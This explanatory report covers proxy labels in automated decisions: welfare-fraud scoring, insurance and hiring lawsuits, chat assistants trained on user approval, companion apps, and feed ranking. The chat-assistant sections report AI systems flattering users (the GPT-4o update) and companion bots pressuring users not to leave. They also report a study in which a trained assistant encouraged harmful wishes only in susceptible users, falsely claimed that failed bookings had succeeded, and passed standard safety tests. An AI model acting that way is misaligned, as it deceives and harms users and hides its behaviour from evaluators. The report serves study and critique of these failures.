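Equal rates of wrongful investigation are only one definition of fairness, and they can conflict with others. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in one group have made serious errors, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a model catches 80 per cent of the errors, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 innocent people in the first group (20 per cent) and 4 of the 80 in the second (5 per cent). The flags are equally reliable for both groups, yet innocent people in the first are four times as likely to face an investigation. Mathematicians have proved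 that when groups make serious errors at different rates, no model can give them the same share of errors caught, the same reliability of flags and the same rate of wrongful flags, apart from special cases such as perfect prediction.

The retrained model then scored real applications in a pilot. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. The biases found in testing are well established because the city itself reported them and outsiders checked its models.

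In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop. They argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that better training data would not have answered.

### Two cases still in court

There is much less evidence about systems that companies haven't opened to outsiders. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that projects how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the families allege the tool overrode doctors' decisions. They say the insurer owed patients the care promised in their policies but relied on the projected number of days instead. If they are right, older patients lost cover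 while they still needed care.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats a claim by the health news site STAT that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected number of days. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours, though individual stays could vary more if the target applied to the average. Such a target would turn the forecast into an instruction and make the tool appear accurate, because staff would end stays close to the dates it had projected.

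The company denies that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need and said coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of each plan.

No court has yet decided whether the families' allegations about the tool are true. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, their requests for six of seven categories of documents. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, shows that the two sides were still arguing about how to calculate damages and that the court had not yet ruled on whether the case could proceed as a class action.

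Even less is known about the tools in a case against Workday, which makes software that employers use to handle job applications. Lada, Neal and colleagues (2025) report in *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* that Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He alleges that its tools for scoring, sorting, ranking or screening applicants penalise older people. He has also brought claims about race and disability.

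In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low bar at that stage. The court has also accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly handed Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In June 2026 the judge declined to dismiss further claims, but the law firm Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

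None of these decisions establishes what Workday's tools predict or whether they disadvantage older people. A hundred rejections may have many causes. If a tool does reject good applicants, the mistake harms them, but the employer is unlikely to notice because its records don't show how well they would have done the job.

### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues argue that failures like these come from predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. The term covers a university that selects applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one that admits everyone above a set exam mark or trains software to imitate its admissions officers.

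"Against Predictive Optimization" searched 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 likely cases of machine learning being used to make decisions about people by predicting their future. It examined eight in detail, including tools for bail, child protection, lending and life insurance. It raised seven objections to each, including that the outcome a tool is trained to predict rarely matches the real goal.

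A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A university may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if the student is moving to another city, tutoring won't help. The group that proposed scoring surgery patients argued that some decisions need only a prediction, such as whether to carry an umbrella, since umbrellas don't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues found no real case as simple as this. The health-care programme wasn't that simple either. Its designers assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and if that was wrong, even a perfect measure of illness might not have picked the patients whom extra nursing would help.

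Developers also overstate how predictable people are. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, draws on 137 facts about each person. Researchers found it no more accurate than people with little or no legal expertise, and a simple formula using two facts did nearly as well. Accuracy may fall further when a tool is used in a new place. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed that the tool would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it at least 76 per cent of the time. An independent study found that it did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

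People need a way to challenge mistaken decisions, but explanations and appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in a child-protection tool produced wrong scores for some families, who had no way to find out. Scores can also change behaviour for the worse. One proposal for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would gain the most years from a transplant, which might have given people with failing kidneys less reason to protect their remaining kidney function. This concern was one reason the proposal was rejected.

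Wang and colleagues conclude that people should treat predictive optimisation as illegitimate unless its developers can justify it, and they give developers 27 questions to answer. They accept that the standard should depend on the stakes. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs much less justification than a court that predicts who will commit a crime.

"Against Predictive Optimization" reports that all seven of its objections apply to all eight tools it examines, but it rates the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for the life-insurance tool. It attributes this partly to companies' secrecy, which is reasonable, but secrecy is a better reason to place the burden of proof on developers than to conclude that a particular tool fails.

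### Compared with human decisions

Defenders of these systems reply that people also rely on bad proxies. Wang and colleagues make much of this case themselves, noting that human judgement is inconsistent and costly, and often follows no stated goal. Written rules can be crude, and interest groups can lobby for rules that favour their members. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and they did not have to write down what they were looking for. The hospital's doctors could see more in a patient's records than a score, but they still enrolled only slightly more Black patients than would be expected from the scores alone.

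A model's label is written down, so critics can examine it and developers can replace it. Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of the bias in their test by changing what the model predicted. They kept the same patients and inputs and needed no new statistical technique. Persuading thousands of doctors to weigh their patients' needs differently would be far harder.

This reply is strong when outsiders can see the label and the records contain a better one, as was true for the health-care researchers. The families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to obtain internal documents, and it came more than two years after they sued. In criminal justice a better label may not exist, because courts have records of arrests but not of every crime, and police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. A developer can therefore switch from predicting one kind of arrest to another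 without getting much closer to what the court wants to know.

Wang and colleagues suggest other methods for such cases. An institution could admit how little anyone can predict, set a minimum standard and hold a lottery among everyone who meets it. It could also use broad categories that the public can understand and debate. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority by age, occupation and medical condition instead of calculating each person's risk of death. Age was used partly as a predictor, since older people were more likely to die, but health workers also came first because many people felt they had earned it, a reason that no label for risk of death would have captured.

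But deciding by category creates its own injustices, and a lottery would be a poor way to set bail. Whether to use a model or an alternative therefore depends on how each would work in practice. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for judging these systems as interventions rather than as isolated predictions. A hospital, for example, would check whether patients get healthier under the new method than under the old one, as well as whether the scores were accurate.

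## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Developers of chat assistants also have to choose a label, and for much of the training they use people's approval of the replies. Approval is easy to collect and often tracks quality, since people tend to dislike replies that are rude, confusing or obviously wrong. It is a poor guide when the most useful reply is one the person doesn't want to hear.

### From ratings to a trained assistant

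An assistant starts as a language model that has learned to continue text from a huge collection of documents. Developers train it to imitate good replies, written by people or by existing models, and then turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard form has three steps:

1. The assistant writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons.
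2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a number. If reply A leads reply B by *d*, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A lead of zero means an even chance, and a lead of 0.41 means a 60 per cent chance. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as.

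When users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat app, they rate a single reply rather than compare it with another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that these ratings cost companies nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train a model directly on them, making replies that earned a thumbs-up more likely and those that earned a thumbs-down less likely.

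A company can also add such ratings to its other reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and that their relative weights shape the assistant's behaviour. The combined reward works much like a feed's ranking score, although OpenAI's account does not give the weights.

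### Why approval rewards agreement

Raters may mark down a reply that corrects a false belief they hold, and may pick the more agreeable of two replies when they can't tell which is right. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that replies matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred in comparisons Anthropic had collected. Training assistants to score well on the resulting reward models sometimes made them less truthful.

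Training can amplify raters' slight preference for agreement into a large effect. Suppose the original model agrees with a mistaken user 30 per cent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60 per cent of comparisons. The reward model then scores the agreeing reply about 0.41 higher. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, training that finds the best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the original 3:7 odds of agreement by e^(0.41/β).

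| Penalty (β) | Replies that agree with the mistaken user |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. With a weak penalty, a 60:40 preference produces an assistant that almost never corrects anyone.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process, in which comparisons produce a biased reward model that makes the assistant more agreeable. It proposes a training method that prevents any rise in agreement and otherwise keeps the assistant as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. In the example, the assistant would still agree with mistaken users 30 per cent of the time, so the method would prevent the problem from getting worse but would not remove it.

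*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of comparison data can solve the problem, because a choice between two replies doesn't record whether the rater found one better or merely more agreeable. This claim seems too strong for questions with checkable answers, since a company can pay raters to look up the facts before choosing. The argument is more convincing for personal advice, where raters have nothing to look up.

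### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot's praise was absurd. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI listed worse effects, including replies that fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

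OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is plausible, because adding a term to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the others, but OpenAI presented it as an early assessment.

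Before the release, OpenAI had run the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Given the users' response, OpenAI chose not to hold back the update on that impression alone. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

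OpenAI's A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem. The model had been partly trained on user approval, and the test measured approval again through thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use.

By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback and let users choose from several personalities.

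Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and their report complicates the company's account. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI also described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored one.

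Return visits also mattered to OpenAI, according to the reporters. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. In its own accounts, OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that the company had hired a firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

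If the employees are right, return visits influenced which version OpenAI released, even if no reward signal included them. Similarly, in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selecting among programs brought back an incentive that the training had left out.

The extent of the harm done by the sycophantic versions is uncertain. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway, and neither figure shows how many cases the chatbot caused or made worse.

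### Effects on ordinary users' judgement

Experiments can test milder effects on people who are not in crisis. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

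These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. The typical model did so for 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so the models usually avoided a verdict. The forum posts were also all ones where people had judged against the writer, so any error had to favour the writer.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants talked to a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how much sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones, shifted participants' answers on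 a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

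Participants also rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, and in the live chat they were 13 per cent more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Training on those ratings would have made an assistant more sycophantic, and a company that tested the change by measuring return visits would probably have kept it.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come as much from criticism making people doubt themselves as from flattery making them confident. It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes disputes, so some participants may have had good reason to feel in the right. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether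 anyone made up with a friend.

### Treating susceptible users differently

Some users would give a thumbs-down to a reply that encouraged a bad habit, while others would welcome it. An assistant that can tell these users apart may learn to treat them differently. Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. Micah Carroll, who had earlier simulated recommenders that changed people's tastes, co-led the work.

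The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users reacted badly when told. In other settings, users asked for advice about a risky choice or raised political questions.

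When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the assistant began giving harmful replies within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users' temptations, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with political views, however extreme.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these were 2 per cent of the total, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else proper advice. Such a small group is enough if the assistant can recognise its members. Suppose encouragement earns a reward of +1 from the susceptible 2 per cent and −1 from everyone else. If the assistant had to treat everyone alike, encouragement would earn −0.96 on average and training would remove it. If it can recognise the 2 per cent, it can encourage only them and gain the +1 rewards without incurring the −1 from everyone else.

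Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data improved the assistant's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

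Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of therapy users were susceptible, the trained assistant scored the same as the original model. A test that averages over ordinary prompts will miss behaviour that appears only with certain people.

The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They also wrote hints of gullibility into the susceptible users' profiles, though the targeting also appeared without such obvious hints. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not that it has done so in any product.

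An assistant usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. But it may know a great deal about a user, especially if the product remembers earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or add-ons, so they gain from longer conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these chatbots write when someone says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps and end each conversation with a farewell.

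Two of the researchers then looked for replies that pressed the user to stay, for example by implying that the chatbot would suffer or by hinting at something left unsaid. They found such replies in 59 per cent of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none.

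The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
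| A pretended physical refusal to let the user go | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea not to leave | 42 | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The hint worked mainly through curiosity, and anger, not enjoyment, helped to explain why people sent more messages after the other tactics. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written back, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated, often politely, that they wanted to leave. An app that counted messages would have recorded each of these replies as engagement.

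The extra time was short, and participants were trying a chatbot for the first time, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have talked to the same companion for months. In another experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others.

De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies design these replies to keep users, and the contrast with Flourish fits that explanation. But several of the apps host characters that users created, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling without anyone at the company intending it. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of companion chatbots, treats risks inferred from companies' incentives as hypotheses to test, separate from harms that researchers have observed.

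### Kindness without agreement

Users' wish for kind replies is legitimate, and developers shouldn't train assistants to ignore it. People who talk to chatbots about their mental health value kind and validating replies, according to *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) reported protests when the company prepared to withdraw GPT-4o completely in February 2026, although only about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used it every day.

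Agreeing with a user can also be correct. Someone who has worked out a sum properly should be told it is right, and someone asking whether they may leave a violent partner does not need to hear arguments for staying. Training an assistant to disagree would make it no more honest than training it to flatter. People also use "sycophancy" for several behaviors, which adds to the difficulty. *Characterizing the spiral* lists endorsing a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, and mirroring the user's emotions.

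In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one. How right participants felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour, and tone made no significant difference to either. A friendly assistant can therefore deliver criticism effectively, and making a sycophantic one sound colder probably wouldn't help.

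Training a model to be warm, however, can change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then tested the models on questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

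The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than the average in the results. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold replies instead, errors hardly rose and in some cases fell, so the extra training alone does not explain the increase.

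The two studies are compatible because one tested how tone affects readers and the other tested how training for tone affects a model. In ordinary writing, people who are being kind often soften or avoid unwelcome facts, and a model that learns the style may also learn the habit. The rewritten replies also contained validating language, which may have directly taught the models some agreement. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so developers who want a warm assistant need to check its accuracy separately, preferably with users who are sad or mistaken.

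Personal disputes have no reference answers, but researchers can test a model without deciding who was right by describing the same dispute to it twice, once from each side. The model might reasonably side with either person, but it shouldn't tell both that they were right. *When the market asks no price* reports that models affirmed both sides in 48 per cent of moral conflicts on the ELEPHANT benchmark.

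### What developers measure now

Some companies now report sycophancy separately. Anthropic defines it as unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and uses an automated audit to score its models from 1 (best) to 10. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60 over roughly 4,000 investigations, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Both scores are low, but the company tested its own models, the comparison has no margins of error, and, as Williams and colleagues showed, a good average can hide bad treatment of a few users.

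In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The same month, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

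OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says it is building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. In 2025 it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should be a better proxy for this aim than a thumbs-up, because people have time to discover that a flattering answer was wrong, though they won't always do so. Someone who left a chat convinced that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault might still be satisfied with the advice a year later, even if the two are still not speaking.

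## Measuring what users value instead of what they click

Companies have known for more than a decade that clicks are a poor proxy for what users value, and most have added other information to their ranking scores, usually to address a specific complaint.

### Fixing one problem at a time

Stray and colleagues (2021) examined how large recommenders had changed in response to criticism and found that companies tended to follow the same three steps. Staff identify and name a problem, find a way for a computer to detect it, and adjust the system to show less of it.

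Staff first noticed that clickbait disappointed the people who opened it, and then needed a way to detect it. Yahoo and Facebook measured how long readers stayed on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. Later, Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. The classifiers worked better than the hand-made signals.

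Engineers can make the adjustment at several points. During training, they can make reducing clickbait one of the model's objectives. When they compare versions of the feed before a launch, they can favour the one with less clickbait, which affects every later change to the product, not just those aimed at clickbait. Or they can leave the model unchanged and have the software rank flagged items lower as it assembles each user's feed.

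Stray and colleagues object that this process is reactive. A problem is often widespread before anyone works on it, and each fix takes months or years of user research, labelling and training. Staff can also only fix problems they notice, so the process favours problems that trouble them and their social circles, and builds in their moral views. They might never notice a harm that affected only speakers of a language nobody on the team could read.

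The labels can introduce further bias. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained a model to detect "toxic" comments, and Twitter tested it as part of a measure of healthy conversation. Stray and colleagues warn that such classifiers can misread people's words in ways that depend on race and gender. For example, if raters mark a word as offensive wherever it appears, the classifier will penalise people who use it affectionately among friends. *The New York Times* used the same model to sort readers' comments before a person reviewed them, so someone could catch its mistakes, but a feed that demotes posts automatically has no such check.

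Even with a perfect clickbait detector, a company would still have to decide what its feed should show instead. As Stray and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper, a news recommender that never promotes a false story still has to choose among the true ones. To make that choice, the company needs some idea of what its users consider good, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them.

### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

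Facebook has asked users whether a post was "worth your time", and YouTube has asked what they thought of a video. Few people will answer many such questions, so companies survey a small random sample of users and train a model to predict how any user would answer for any post or video. They then add the prediction to the ranking score.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how this works at TikTok. One survey asks whether the user liked a video, and another asks whether it is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. The model predicts the probability of each answer, and the score becomes:

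score = other terms + *w*₁ × P(answer 1) + *w*₂ × P(answer 2) + …

The other terms include predicted likes and follows. The company sets a separate weight for each answer, just as it sets the weights on engagement.

Take posts A and B, which scored 0.087 and 1.115 with Twitter's 2023 weights. Suppose the model predicts a 70 per cent chance that the user would call post A worth their time, and a 20 per cent chance for post B. If the survey term has weight *w*, post A overtakes post B when

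0.087 + 0.7*w* > 1.115 + 0.2*w*

which means *w* must be above about 2.06. That looks small beside the weight of 13.5 on a reply. But users rarely reply to a post, whereas the predicted chance of a good survey answer is often large, so a small weight on it goes a long way.

Real predictions are usually less decisive. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where people from seven platforms shared what they knew. Its co-authors include Pinterest and LinkedIn staff. Five of the seven platforms already predicted users' survey answers. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people gave, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

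If half of all users answer yes, the answers, counted as 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model's probabilities are also accurate on average, a correlation of 0.2 means its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Most predictions then lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so a gap as wide as the one between posts A and B would be very unusual. With more typical predictions of 0.55 and 0.45, post A would need a survey weight of about 10.3 to rank above post B. A weight that large would also magnify the model's mistakes.

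These models also rely heavily on engagement. In Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the survey model for Facebook's short videos takes the main model's existing predictions as inputs. In effect, it learns which combinations of predicted likes, shares and viewing time go with a good survey answer. Behaviour therefore remains the source of information about most users, but the surveys help the company interpret it better.

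### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Twitter also collected explicit opinions by letting users click "See less often" on tweets it recommended in notifications. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used those clicks to estimate how strongly other behaviours suggest that someone values a tweet.

The researchers treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V. They want to estimate P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that a user values a tweet given everything the user did with it. Nobody can observe V, so the method relies on an anchor, one behaviour whose relation to value the researchers are willing to assume. Their anchor is clicking "See less often", which they assume people never do on a tweet they value.

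The method also needs the anchor to meet three conditions:

- It must carry information about value whatever else the user did.
- No other behaviour may depend on it. This is plausible for a complaint, which is usually the last thing a user does with a tweet.
- Once someone has complained, knowing what they did beforehand, such as opening the tweet, must add nothing about whether they valued it.

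Finally, the researchers needed a starting point, so they assumed that users valued half of the notifications Twitter's algorithm had chosen and none of those Twitter had sent at random.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the estimate works. Suppose the algorithm sends 1,000 notifications, so users value 500 of them.

1. Users click on 300 of the 1,000. They also click on 21 per cent of randomly sent notifications, none of which they value. So about 105 of the 500 unvalued notifications get a click, and the other 195 clicks are on valued ones. A click therefore means a 65 per cent chance of value.
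2. Of the 300 clicked notifications, 21 lead to a complaint. All 21 must be among the 105 unvalued ones, so users complain about one in five of those.
3. Users reply to 100 of the clicked tweets and complain about one of these. One complaint implies about five unvalued tweets, so a reply means a 95 per cent chance of value.

Milli and colleagues fitted the full version to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. They had to specify which behaviours depend on which, and a mistake there could reverse the results. People often open a tweet before complaining about it, and the table compares their final model with one that ignored this.

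| Behaviour | Chance of value, ignoring that link | Chance of value, final model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watching the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Clicking a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The starting assumption was a 0.5 chance of value, so most behaviours in the faulty model counted as evidence against value. The final model also learned from combinations of behaviours. A long stay in the app raised the chance of value to 0.91 after the user opened a notification from the home screen, but the chance was only 0.64 after a click inside the app, presumably because that user was already there. A weighted sum with one fixed weight for time spent can't capture this difference.

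Unlike a table of weights, the method requires the company to state what it means by value. But Milli and colleagues mainly checked whether the results looked sensible, for instance whether a reply counted for more than a click. They did not report whether the estimates matched what users said they valued, or whether a feed built on those estimates made anyone better off.

The choice of anchor is also open to dispute. Milli and colleagues decided against likes because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. "See less often" is also ambiguous, since someone can enjoy a tweet and still want fewer on the subject. And a user who is furious with a tweet may stay to argue without ever clicking "See less often". The method would count that angry reply as strong evidence of value, although it could be the kind of reply that made post B win. Milli's later audit of Twitter's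 feed avoided this problem by asking users directly.

### Waiting for the effects to show

After a company adds something to its score, it has to decide whether the change worked. Tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. To see longer-term effects, companies use a holdout, a random group of users who don't get the change for months or years.

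YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like. After three weeks people were watching 0.5 per cent less, but after three months viewing had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group. Facebook did the reverse experiment, removing many of the quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from some users' ranking. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A test of a few weeks would have misled both companies about what kept people using their products.

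The YouTube figures and Facebook's two-year result became public through books, not published studies, so outsiders can't check how precise they are. Companies may also be more willing to discuss quality measures that turned out to be good for business. Still, most workshop participants agreed from experience that many kinds of quality measures help retain users.

Long tests can also favour ranking by engagement. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the platform had fallen 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 study found that they saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. Neither result shows that those users were worse off.

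Better measurement can sometimes reduce use of a feature without reducing overall engagement. A model that picks the notifications people are likely to click will pick many for people who were about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram instead targeted notifications that would change what the user did. It sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

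The evidence for surveys is newer. In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking helped retention, although several platforms had said privately that it did. TikTok and Meta staff have since published some evidence. TikTok's survey model reduced reports by 1.75 per cent and dislikes by 2.57 per cent, and an improved design raised long-term retention by 0.01 per cent.

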